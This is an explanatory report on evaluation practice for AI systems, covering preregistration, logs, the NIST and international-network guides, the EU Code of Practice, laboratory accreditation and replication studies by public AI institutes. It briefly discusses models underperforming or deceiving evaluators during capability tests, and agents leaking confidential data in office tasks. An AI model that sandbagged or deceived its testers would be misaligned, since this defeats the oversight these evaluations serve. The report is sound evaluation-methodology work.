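Preregistration means writing down and dating the plan for an evaluation before seeing the results. The plan should name the main score, the number of runs, the rules for excluding items, and the result that would change the decision. A plan for the benefits test could have read: "We will average five runs, count timeouts as failures, and recommend the chatbot only if it scores at least 80%." The contractor could still have reported 82%, but the agency would have seen at once that this departed from the plan.

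Under STREAM, a developer should say what scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it set those thresholds before the run. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and more testing is needed. Without a threshold set in advance, a developer whose model scored 63% could decide afterwards that the threshold was 65%.

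Preregistration appears to be rare. In the Evaluation Cards data, the field for a link to a registered plan was empty for every benchmark. Ghosh and colleagues hope to link PREP-Eval, a proposed protocol for registering AI evaluations, to the cards once it is in use.

A plan can be flexible. If the contractor discovers that a software fault caused the timeouts, it can fix the fault and rerun the test, as long as it records the change and keeps the original result. Even with preregistration, an evaluator could do a secret run first and write the plan around the result. Requiring the evaluator to file the plan with the agency before getting access to the model would make that much harder.

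### After the run: version numbers and logs

Evaluations change after their first use, as builders correct answers, replace outdated questions and rewrite judges' instructions. Each change to the items, code or grading needs a new version number and a note of what changed, and every score should be labelled with the version that produced it. Suppose the contractor corrects 12 reference answers and the chatbot's score rises by three points. The chatbot may not have improved, and regrading the old logs with the corrected answers would show how much of the rise came from the corrections.

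Corrections should not erase the original record. In Every Eval Ever, nobody can alter an accepted record, so contributors must file a separate correction or retraction. Each run also has its own identifier. Conflicting results, such as the two scores for LLaMA 65B, therefore stay visible for auditors to investigate.

Logs of individual answers can show why two results differ, which averages cannot. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of tests, and compared the results with HELM's official records item by item. On one benchmark, the two runs had used different examples because the order of the rows in the source data had changed. On another, the official records for Pythia, an open model, contained empty answers that had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. The empty answers were probably caused by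 a fault in the software serving the model, but someone who saw only the official average would have blamed the model itself. When details of how a model had been run were missing, the researchers could not always identify the cause of a difference, even with item-level records.

The agency should require the contractor to keep full logs for as long as the agency relies on the result, plus any further period in which someone could challenge the decision. The developer may have withdrawn the model by then, which would leave the logs as the only evidence of how it behaved. The logs should include failed and interrupted attempts, since those are most likely to have been left out of the score.

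### Objections to asking for more paperwork

Complete documentation does not guarantee a good evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report can fully meet the STREAM standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, because the standard covers only reporting. Ghosh and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which developers present complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation. They therefore award no grades or pass marks, but admit that they cannot fully prevent this misreading.

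The objection is a good reason not to score tests on how complete their documentation is, but the documentation is still useful. For example, an outsider who reads τ-bench's scoring rule can see why an agent that did nothing passed some of the tasks. Without the rule, the flaw could go unnoticed for years. False entries are a harder problem, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that disclosures are difficult to verify. The agency can at least recalculate the score from the logs and check a few other entries against them.

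The time reporting takes is a more serious concern for small evaluators. Staufer and colleagues concede that evaluators often have too little time for full reporting, especially in small organisations or urgent evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues say that evaluators can meet many of STREAM's criteria in a few sentences, and they provide a three-page template. Every Eval Ever reduces the work further by accepting partial records and automatically converting logs from common testing software.

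Automation helps less with documenting the method. Sokol and colleagues had a language model draft 100 benchmark cards from published papers and asked the benchmarks' creators to check them. Of the 25 who replied, only ten said everything was correct or needed at most minor clarification, so someone who knows the test still has to read the draft. A small evaluator could start with the fields that might reverse the agency's decision. In the 82% example, these were the model version, exclusions, discarded runs, limits and grading.

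Some records are dangerous or private. Logs from a chemical weapons test could help an attacker, and logs based on real benefits enquiries could identify claimants. STREAM lets developers leave sensitive details out of a public report if they show them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about what it saw. ISED suggests describing how the builder created and validated a sensitive dataset, perhaps with invented examples, and giving trusted bodies more detail than the public. Under either arrangement, an evaluator can still publish the number of items, the exclusions and who paid for the work, which are rarely dangerous to disclose.

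## What standards and best-practice guides add

The benefits contractor's records show that it ran its test five times and reported the best run. When the agency objects, the contractor replies that its contract did not require it to average the runs. A shared standard would have settled how to report repeated runs before testing began. Without one, the two sides have to agree on good practice before they can discuss the chatbot.

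Standards and best-practice guides help partly by defining terms. In everyday use, verifying an evaluation means checking both that it works as its builder describes and that it suits its purpose. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) uses narrower definitions from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management, in which verification means checking whether a product meets its specification and validation means checking whether it meets the needs of its intended use. A contractor that describes its test as "verified" may mean only that the software does what the design document describes.

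A standard also gives the auditor a list of expected steps. If one step is to adjust prompts on one set of items and report the score on another, the auditor can check the logs for items that appear in both sets. This is much quicker than working out from scratch everything that could have gone wrong. An evaluator may have a good reason to depart from the list. For example, they might report a single run because each run costs $50,000, and the auditor can then judge whether that reason is good enough for the decision at hand.

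### Guides, standards, laws and accreditation

People use "standard" loosely for several things that oblige evaluators to different degrees.

| | Who decides what it contains | Why an evaluator would follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guide | The organisation that publishes it | By choice, or because a contract cites it |
| Consensus standard | Participants in a recognised standards body, by agreement | By choice, or because a contract or law cites it |
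| Legal requirement | A legislature or regulator | Because the law provides penalties |
| Accreditation of a laboratory | An accreditation body, which assesses the laboratory against a standard | Because customers or a regulator ask for it |

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, uses a definition of a consensus standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Under this definition, the participants must have reached consensus and a recognised body must have approved the document. A guide need not meet either condition. Most guidance on AI evaluations is still in the first row of the table. A public body can give a guide more force by writing it into a contract, as the benefits agency could have done before the contractor's first run.

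### The NIST draft

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is one of the two guides closest to what an adopting agency needs. NIST's AI office released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a final version, so an agency citing the document should identify it as a draft and give its date.

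The practices fall into three stages. First, evaluators define what they want to measure and how they will use the results, then select benchmarks and document whether each one measures that directly or is only a proxy. Second, they design the protocol, implement and run the evaluation, track the runs and find bugs. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, identifies internet access as an especially important setting at this stage, because a model that can search the web may find the answers. Third, evaluators analyse the results and report them with a confidence interval or standard error, keeping their claims within the benchmark's scope.

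NIST labels some practices "emerging", including releasing transcripts and measuring worst-case behaviour. An auditor should probably be more lenient when an evaluation omits one of these than when it omits a standard error.

The draft covers only automated benchmarks. Smith reports that these work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well for tasks that are subjective, change or involve people. The benefits agency's simulated enquiries meet some of these conditions, since a program can check the claimant's final record, but it is harder to automate a check of whether a worried claimant would understand the advice. NIST has since started on other types of test. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft, open for comment until 22 February, on studies of uplift, meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person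 can already do.

Two more NIST projects deal with testing in general. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces an August draft that sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The other project is the testing standard whose outline defines "verification" narrowly. It is meant to become a consensus standard, and NIST plans to submit it to the US committee that feeds into the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI.

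### The international network's guide

The July 2026 guide from NAAIMES, the network of public AI institutes, fits the benefits agency's situation more closely because it addresses evaluators who use tests that someone else built. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

NAAIMES recommends starting with a survey of public benchmarks and writing down what each should measure and how that relates to the objective. Evaluators of the most capable models should check for saturation, which means that the best models all score so high that the test no longer separates them. They then check each candidate as follows:

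1. Document what the benchmark claims to measure and how accurate the claim is, reading test items where possible.
2. Establish whether it measures the construct directly, measures something related, or predicts an outcome of interest.
3. Check that its difficulty suits the intended use, with a sound human or other baseline if the purpose is to compare AI with an alternative.
4. Assess its quality, including the variety and number of items and the risk of contamination (a model's earlier exposure to the test items).
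5. Consider the cost, whether it works with different AI systems, and whether others have published results on it.

The contractor's original multiple-choice law test would have had difficulty with the second step. It measured something related to good advice rather than advice quality itself, so the contractor would have had to produce evidence that the two were related. An agency could use the same five steps as questions for a builder, though the network gives no threshold for passing any of them.

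The network also says that graders should always apply the same criteria to every model, because different criteria would spoil the comparison. Prompts may need to differ if the aim is to find the best that each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. An auditor who finds that two chatbots were given different instructions therefore needs to know the evaluation's aim before calling the comparison unfair.

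Adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's ability is called elicitation, and it creates an opportunity for error. If the contractor tries twenty wordings on the test enquiries and reports the best, part of the improvement may come from luck or from fitting the wording to those particular enquiries. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three separate sets:

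- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over

Splitting a small test by these percentages can leave too few items for a precise score. Out of 320 benefits enquiries, an evaluator might use five for exploration and 240 for tuning, leaving 75 for the reported score. At a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error would be √(0.75 × 0.25 / 75), or 5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for all 320. The 95% interval would run from about 65% to 85%, too wide to show whether the chatbot meets the agency's 80% threshold.

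The network recognises part of the problem in a footnote, where it says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. The agency could ask the contractor to tune on 60 enquiries and keep 255 for the score, which would reduce the standard error to 2.7 points. It should also keep different versions of the same case in the same set. Otherwise the contractor could tune the chatbot on one version of a widow's housing claim and then test it on another.

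The guide leaves out a lot that the agency needs. It does not cover building an evaluation, testing safeguards, expert assessment of professional skills, studies of uplift, or tests of how a model is inclined to behave. It also excludes tests of agents, although the network notes that many of the practices apply to them. The benefits chatbot is an agent because it opens case files and changes records, so the guide does not cover questions such as whether one task leaves data behind for the next.

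For advice on agents, the network refers readers to other sources, including the NIST draft and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues. A newer guide, *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026), published in December, proposes a five-stage plan for building agent benchmarks. The plan covers isolating tasks from one another, securing the test environment, and checking the grader's quality with control submissions.

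Interpreting results is also outside the guide's scope, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still have no advice on whether 74% is good enough for claimants. The NIST draft also covers analysis and how to limit the claims made from the results, but it cannot set the agency's threshold either.

The two guides largely agree, but NAAIMES built its guide on the NIST draft, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than if they had been written independently. NIST reported in February 2026 that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the efforts of NIST's own office. If the NIST draft contains a mistake, the network may have copied it.

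### What the EU Code asks of developers

The EU comes closest to requiring good evaluation practice by law. The AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the code is voluntary and that providers can show compliance by other appropriate means. It gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules.

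Appendix 3 of that chapter requires signatories' evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov and colleagues proposed these three properties in 2024, along with a fourth, portability.

The appendix also covers elicitation, because a model that underperforms in a test may look safer than it is. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing. According to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the elicitation effort must match both what potential misusers could achieve and the model's expected use.

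Finally, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the provider has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must have adequate access, for example to the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still asking experts what independence and qualifications such evaluators should have. A provider that says it used "qualified" evaluators should therefore explain who they were and why they qualified.

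These duties apply to the provider that signs the Code, not to a contractor that sells the benefits agency a test. Signing commits the provider to the requirements but does not show that a particular evaluation met them. The agency can still ask the contractor for evidence under each of the Code's headings.

### Validating a method and checking a laboratory

Laboratories that test water, steel or blood have dealt for decades with the problem of using methods that others developed. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, divides this problem into two tasks.

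Validation shows that a method suits its intended use. A laboratory must validate methods it developed itself, non-standard methods, and standard methods it has modified or wants to use outside their intended scope. It might compare its results with a reference standard or another method, vary the conditions to see how much the results change, or compare results with other laboratories.

To verify an established method, a laboratory must show that it can achieve the required performance before using the method. This is narrower than the everyday sense of verifying an evaluation, which also includes validating the method itself.

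The benefits test is the contractor's own method, so somebody has to validate it. The marked conversations with specialists would contribute to that. If a second country's benefits agency later adopted the test with its own laws and claimants, the test would need new validation because it would be used outside its original scope. If the first agency hired a university to run the unchanged test, the university would mainly need to verify that it could do so.

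One way to verify this is to run a model with known results. Suppose the contractor ran an open model five times and got an average of 74%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The university runs the same model on the same items three times and gets 66%. If its runs vary by the same amount, the standard error of the difference is:

2 × √(1/5 + 1/3) ≈ 1.5 points

A gap of eight points is more than five times that, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The university might be using different software or a degraded copy of the model. NAAIMES recommends a similar comparison with published scores but suggests using the exploratory set. A set of two to five items would expose only gross failures, so a careful agency would use more.

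The comparison with physical testing is limited because a chemist can buy a reference sample with a known concentration of lead, but there is no language model whose true ability to give benefits advice is known. A matching score therefore shows only that the university ran the test as the contractor did.

An accreditation body can assess a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025 and accredit it for particular tests. Accreditation gives customers a reason to trust the laboratory's competence in those tests, but it does not guarantee every result. The benefits agency would learn almost nothing about a laboratory's skill in judging advice from an accreditation for testing network equipment. There are separate proposals to create an accreditation body specifically for AI evaluations.

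A competent laboratory can still lack the freedom to do good work. AEF-1, which Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, is a standard for independent evaluations by third parties. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise what it asks for:

- access to the model, with open-ended queries as the minimum and access to its internals as the ideal
- enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests
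- enough time for a thorough assessment
- freedom to decide the scope and methods and how to present the results
- transparency about the methods

An agency can turn these into questions about any outside evaluation. If a developer gave the evaluator only three days and the right to approve the report, a finding of "no serious problems" would deserve less weight, even if every calculation was correct.

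AEF-1 applies to a specific evaluation, and Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes an evaluator with enough access to carry it out. They are more interested in who can get and keep that access. In the network's 2025 exercise on agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models. Their contribution was substantial, but it does not show that Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. An agency that plans to retest a chatbot every year should therefore ask whether its evaluator will still have access for each retest.

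### What commenters wanted NIST to change

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises the draft's three-stage structure but argues that the draft focuses too much on accuracy. The researchers had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, using twelve measures of reliability. These cover whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions, can predict its own failures, and avoids severe ones. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

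Suppose two benefits chatbots each answer an average of 70% of enquiries correctly over five runs. The first always succeeds on the same 70% and always fails on the rest, which all involve self-employment, so the agency could send those claimants to a caseworker. The second has a 70% chance of success on every enquiry, so it would get the same enquiry right five times in a row only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and the agency couldn't tell in advance which claimants to send to a caseworker.

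The draft treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want multiple runs to be a basic requirement, and they also want evaluators to vary prompt wording, introduce faults such as timeouts, and report how severe failures are. They have their own framework to promote, and they describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. But their point about consistency doesn't depend on that framework, because anyone with item-level results from several runs can check it.

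The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, and 17 other groups wrote in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that even a well-executed evaluation can miss discrimination if nobody included it in the objectives. NFHA had applied the draft guidance to a test of whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas depending on their race, and concluded that the most important decisions came in the first stage, when evaluators choose what to measure.

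The groups want evaluators in high-stakes areas to test for disparate treatment (different answers to otherwise identical requests from people in different protected groups) and disparate impact (worse outcomes for one group). They also want evaluators to document whether a benchmark can detect such differences.

An average can hide gaps between groups. If 85% of claimants write fluent English and get correct advice 84% of the time, while the other 15% get it only 57% of the time, the overall figure is still 80%, and the benefits chatbot would reach the agency's threshold. A contractor could report that figure with a correctly calculated confidence interval and full logs, and the agency would learn about the gap only if someone looked for it.

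In NFHA's trial, manual checks caught invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The team also identified a risk that a judge model's provider could withdraw it, which would break the procedure. The letter repeatedly asks NIST to "require" things, which a voluntary guide can't do. Agencies that buy AI systems could require them in contracts, and they are also better placed than NIST to know which groups their services tend to fail.

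### Whether standards can come too early

Some of this advice will turn out to be wrong, and a standard can make a mistake harder to correct. Once evaluators have built software around a method and agencies have put it in contracts, replacing it costs money and breaks comparisons with earlier scores. Developers may also train their models to do well on whatever the standard measures. On this view, letting methods compete for a few more years would be better, because a weak method that everyone uses could do more harm than several methods whose conflicting results attract scrutiny.

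NIST shares part of this concern. Its outline for a testing standard avoids prescribing specific methods because NIST considers the field too fast-moving. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, commended this choice in its *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025).

The usual reply is that standards can change, and NIST promises in its draft on benchmarks to make updates as the field advances. Waiting also has drawbacks, since agencies are already making decisions based on tests. The EU had already made evaluations of general-purpose AI mandatory when Paskov and colleagues wrote that no standards existed for them. Without an agreed practice, each agency would have to argue with each contractor about averaging runs.

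Some of these documents are more likely than others to be revised as promised. NIST can update its own guide whenever it wants. But if the ISO and IEC subcommittee takes up the testing standard, NIST doesn't expect to maintain it and will have no more influence than a typical contributor. A method written into law could take even longer to change. The network's 70–80% tuning share is harmless as a rule of thumb, but if the law required it, small tests would produce very imprecise scores.

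The argument against early standards is therefore strong for detailed methods but much weaker for terms and records. A requirement to report discarded runs, for example, seems unlikely to hold back a better way of testing chatbots. The EU's "state of the art" wording also avoids freezing a method, because the obligation changes as techniques improve.

Flexible wording makes compliance harder to audit, though. An auditor can quickly check whether an evaluator ran a test five times, but needs expert knowledge to decide whether its elicitation was state of the art. If a standard requires only an "appropriate" method, almost any evaluator can claim to conform. For the benefits test, the agency could require specific records and set a few firm rules, such as keeping tuning and evaluation items separate. It could let the contractor depart from those rules if the contractor gives its reasons before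 the run.

### What conformity leaves unproved

The contractor could have followed most of the advice in both main guides and still had the wrong test for deciding whether claimants can use the chatbot without a caseworker. With its original 400 multiple-choice questions, it could have defined the construct as "knowledge of benefits law", chosen questions to match, split them properly, kept every log, reported a standard error and limited its claims to questions of that kind.

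Comparing an evaluator's records with a guide can show that the evaluator took certain precautions. It does not prove that the answer key is correct, that the grader is accurate, that the evaluation measures what the agency cares about, or that the evaluator kept honest records. If the only evidence is the evaluator's own statement that it followed NIST AI 800-2, the agency has learned only what the evaluator intended to do.

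A score for disclosure has the same limits. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers on how fully they described their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone, in one pass, and does not claim that a high score makes a paper's results trustworthy. In an article about a NIST draft on testing, the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights similarly advises organisations to ask whether an evaluation told them what they needed to know, and to worry less about whether a system "passed".

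No study appears to show that following these guides produces better evaluations. The guides are probably too new, and researchers have not agreed on how to conduct such a study. Lane reported in January 2026 that there was no formal or shared method for measuring whether AI standards achieve goals such as innovation and trust. Her report proposes an approach, which includes comparing a group affected by a standard with a similar unaffected group, but this is not yet a full method. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), an earlier guide, is suitably cautious and offers practices that "may promote" validity and reproducibility.

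The nearest evidence comes from a checklist rather than an official guide. Zhu and colleagues reported that applying their checklist to CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%. This improved a real benchmark, but it is only one case, and the checklist's creators applied it themselves. A better study would give a guide to some teams of test builders and not to others, then have auditors count the faults in each team's tests without knowing which teams had used it.

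## Replication by other institutes and researchers

An evaluator can follow a guide closely and still get a result that nobody else can reproduce. The only way to find out is for another team to repeat the evaluation. When the university hired by the benefits agency did this, it scored an open model at 66%, while the contractor had scored it at 74%. The two teams must have done something differently, but the scores don't show which of them, if either, made a mistake.

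### Four ways to check a result

Another team can reanalyse the stored logs, rerun the original code, reimplement the test from its description, or measure the same construct with new items, and each check reveals different problems.

| Check | What stays the same | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysing logs | The model's outputs | Wrong sums, doubtful exclusions, scores that depend on the marking rule | Faults in how the test ran |
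| Rerunning the code | Tasks, software and grader | Missing files, unrecorded settings, a lucky run | Faults in the code, which will recur |
| Reimplementing the test | Tasks and the documented method | Results that depend on one team's software | Bad tasks and wrong reference answers |
| Using new items | Only the construct | Results that depend on the original tasks | Why the two sets of scores differ |

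Reanalysis takes the fewest resources because nobody has to rerun the model, and it can still change a result substantially. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) kept the outputs of several benchmarks fixed and changed only the scoring rule. On MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, the pass rate was 34.2% or 13.3%, depending on the definition of a pass. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places when the grader changed. Researchers can also use logs to answer questions that the original team did not ask. In the public logs of a tool-safety test called GAP, 20.6% of the responses certified as safe came with a forbidden tool call.

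Other researchers can reanalyze an evaluation only if the original team kept all its records. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models, and none showed the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score.

A second team needs the exact inputs to rerun an evaluation. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) recommends supplying them in frozen form, because instructions for regenerating them may produce something different a few months later. Moving a test to new software can also change its results. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes a project to convert agent benchmarks to a common format, reports that small differences in prompt templates or default settings can shift scores by several points. The project therefore runs the original and converted versions under matched conditions, and accepts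 a conversion only if the average scores agree within a margin consistent with their standard errors.

A team that reimplements a test has to decide what to do when the description is incomplete or contradicts the code. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, separately records what each benchmark's documentation describes, what its released code does, and how the auditors resolved any conflict. Other choices may also be reasonable, so a score that differs from the original can result from an ambiguous description rather than an error in the original result.

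Of the four checks, only testing on new items can show whether a result extends beyond the original tasks. For the benefits test, other specialists could write 300 enquiries from different helpline records. If the chatbot scored lower on them, the contractor might have tuned it to the first set, or the new enquiries might be harder. Running a few other chatbots on both sets would help distinguish these explanations, because harder enquiries should lower the other chatbots' scores too.

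The ACM, a professional body for computing, uses "reproducing" for obtaining a result again with the original team's materials and "replicating" for obtaining it with independently developed ones. But *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have defined the two words in contradictory ways. An agency told that a test has been "replicated" should therefore ask whether the check used the original materials or independently developed ones.

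To investigate its eight-point gap, the university would do best to start with the easiest check, which is to grade the contractor's logs with its own copy of the grader. If it gets the contractor's score of 74%, the two teams grade alike and the difference arose when they ran the model. If it gets its own earlier score of 66%, the grading is the likely cause.

### Three institutes and one model in 2024

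The US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes had to explain a similar gap in the first joint test by the international network of public AI institutes. In October and November 2024, they each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B, mainly to learn how to test together. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) acknowledges that some benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

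On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason before answering. The US and Singapore used the same examples, but Singapore got 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the difference to the limit on the length of the model's output and the way their software extracted the final answer. A correct solution can be marked wrong if the model reaches the limit before it gives an answer, or if the software extracts the wrong number from several lines of working. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

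Singapore could have rerun its own code many times without noticing the error. It was found because two other teams had built the test differently. But people look hardest for mistakes when their results disagree. If all three teams had used the same faulty settings, they might have agreed on about 90% and stopped there, so reading some logs is worthwhile even when the scores match.

The results on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, differed for another reason. These results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

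| Institute | Worked examples | Reasoning first | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 |

The institutes had deliberately written different prompts to see how much the prompt mattered, and the US had spent extra time improving its own. The US and UK set-ups differed in both reasoning and instructions, so the results cannot show how much each difference contributed to the 9.4-point gap.

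Debugging could not make these scores agree, so the institutes looked at how performance varied across prompting strategies. An agency would have to choose the figure that fits its purpose. The scores in the seventies are a better guide if staff will type basic instructions. For estimating what a determined user could get out of the model, 82.7 is more relevant, though it might still be too low.

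### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

In June 2026, the Singapore and Korean institutes published a much more demanding comparison, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues). It describes 12 scenarios, six designed by each institute, in which an AI agent has to do ordinary office work without leaking sensitive information. In one of Singapore's scenarios, the agent arranges a meeting with an outside company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting also include the fact that the agent's own company is considering suing the outside company, which only colleagues should be told.

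The institutes tested three agents, based on models they call A, B and C, and ran each agent ten times on each scenario. They shared the scenarios, the marking criteria and a fourth model, D, which was both the simulated user and the LLM judge. They built the rest separately. Singapore used its own software with imitation or locally installed tools, while Korea used Inspect, the UK institute's testing framework, with live or locally installed tools. They also set different limits on how long an agent could work. The institutes wanted to see whether their findings would hold despite these differences.

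A run counted as fully successful only if the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety:

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's laboratory | Korea's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 9 of 60 (15.0%) |
| Singapore's | B | 35 of 60 (58.3%) | 21 of 60 (35.0%) |
| Singapore's | C | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Korea's | A | 12 of 56 (21.4%) | 12 of 60 (20.0%) |
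| Korea's | B | 20 of 55 (36.4%) | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |
| Korea's | C | 10 of 52 (19.2%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) |

Five of the six pairs are within five points of each other, which is close agreement for separately built systems. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, with a gap of 23.3 points. A simple test compares this gap with its standard error. Across both laboratories, B succeeded in 56 of 120 runs (46.7%), so:

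standard error = √(0.467 × 0.533 × (1/60 + 1/60)) ≈ 0.091, or 9.1 points

z = 23.3 / 9.1 ≈ 2.6

If the laboratories were equivalent and all the runs independent, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 1% of the time.

That figure overstates the evidence if the agency wants to know whether the two set-ups differ in general. The 60 runs in each laboratory are ten attempts at each of six scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario are not independent. If one of Korea's tools was hard for Model B to use, up to ten runs could fail for the same reason. Comparing the laboratories by scenario gives only six data points, and one of those is a tie because Model B succeeded every time in both. Even if Singapore scored higher on all five of the others, a test that counted only the direction of each difference would give a p-value of about 6% (2 × 0.5⁵), which is above the usual 5% threshold.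 This is also the largest of six gaps, and the largest of several gaps is more likely to look significant by chance. The gap on these six scenarios is probably real, but it is weak evidence about how the set-ups would compare on other scenarios.

The detailed results suggest that the gap came almost entirely from correctness, since Model B was fully safe in all 60 runs in Singapore's laboratory and in 59 of 60 in Korea's. B met 292 of the 320 correctness criteria in Singapore's laboratory and 274 in Korea's, a drop of less than six percentage points. The drop in successful runs was four times as large because a run failed if it missed a single criterion.

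On Korea's scenarios, the two laboratories ranked Models A and B in opposite orders on correctness. In Singapore's laboratory, B met 93.5% of the correctness criteria and A met 86.4%. In Korea's, A met 90.2% and B met 84.5%. However, Singapore had left out four of A's runs and five of B's because they did not finish within the limit, and Korea had no such runs. Counting the missing runs as failures on every criterion would lower Singapore's figures to about 81% for A and 87% for B. The order would still reverse, but the laboratories would nearly agree on B and differ mainly on A. Human reviewers in Korea's laboratory also disagreed with the judge on 9 of the 75 marks they checked for B on these scenarios, so grading errors could account for some of the reversal.

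### Which conclusions survived

Several of the study's conclusions held in both laboratories. No model was fully correct and safe across all the scenarios, and Model B was the safest of the three on both sets. Agents that did the task correctly often leaked information. For example, in one of Singapore's scenarios, a pushy customer asks for details of the company's suppliers. In Singapore's laboratory, Model A met 100% of the correctness criteria but only 43.3% of the safety criteria. In Korea's, it met 93.3% of the correctness criteria and 58.3% of the safety criteria.

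An agency could therefore use the study to choose the agent least likely to leak data, but not the one best at completing tasks. It should also be careful with pass thresholds, because if it required full success in half of the runs on Singapore's scenarios, Model B would pass in one laboratory and fail in the other.

The two sets of scenarios also work as a test with new items. Changing the scenarios affected Model B's safety results far more than changing the laboratory did. In Singapore's laboratory, Model B was fully safe in 100% of runs on Singapore's scenarios but only 60% on Korea's. In Korea's laboratory, the figures were 98% and 53% of the runs in which its safety could be judged. The institutes found these similar drops using software they had built separately. An agency that had seen only the results on Singapore's scenarios would have thought Model B almost perfectly safe.

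Baek and colleagues included the differences in tools, software and limits by design and did not try to separate their effects. To find the cause of the gap for Model B, the institutes could swap one component at a time, for example by running Singapore's tools with Korea's software. This would take more runs but show later adopters which details have to match.

### Published studies that others could not repeat

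The institutes could ask each other for code and explanations. Most outsiders have only what the original team published, and Angermeir and colleagues tested whether that is enough to rerun a study. They looked at 85 articles that used language models, from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of those seemed to provide the code and data needed for a rerun. Only five of those 18 had complete, working code and data.

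The researchers repeated all or part of each of the five studies up to 30 times and could not fully reproduce any of them. They judged two partly reproducible and three not reproducible. The clearest failure involved a study by Pan and colleagues, which had reported that a language model correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other programming languages. In 15 new runs, the figure never exceeded 56%. The article had named the model only as GPT-4, so the team had to pick a version, and the two groups may have tested different ones.

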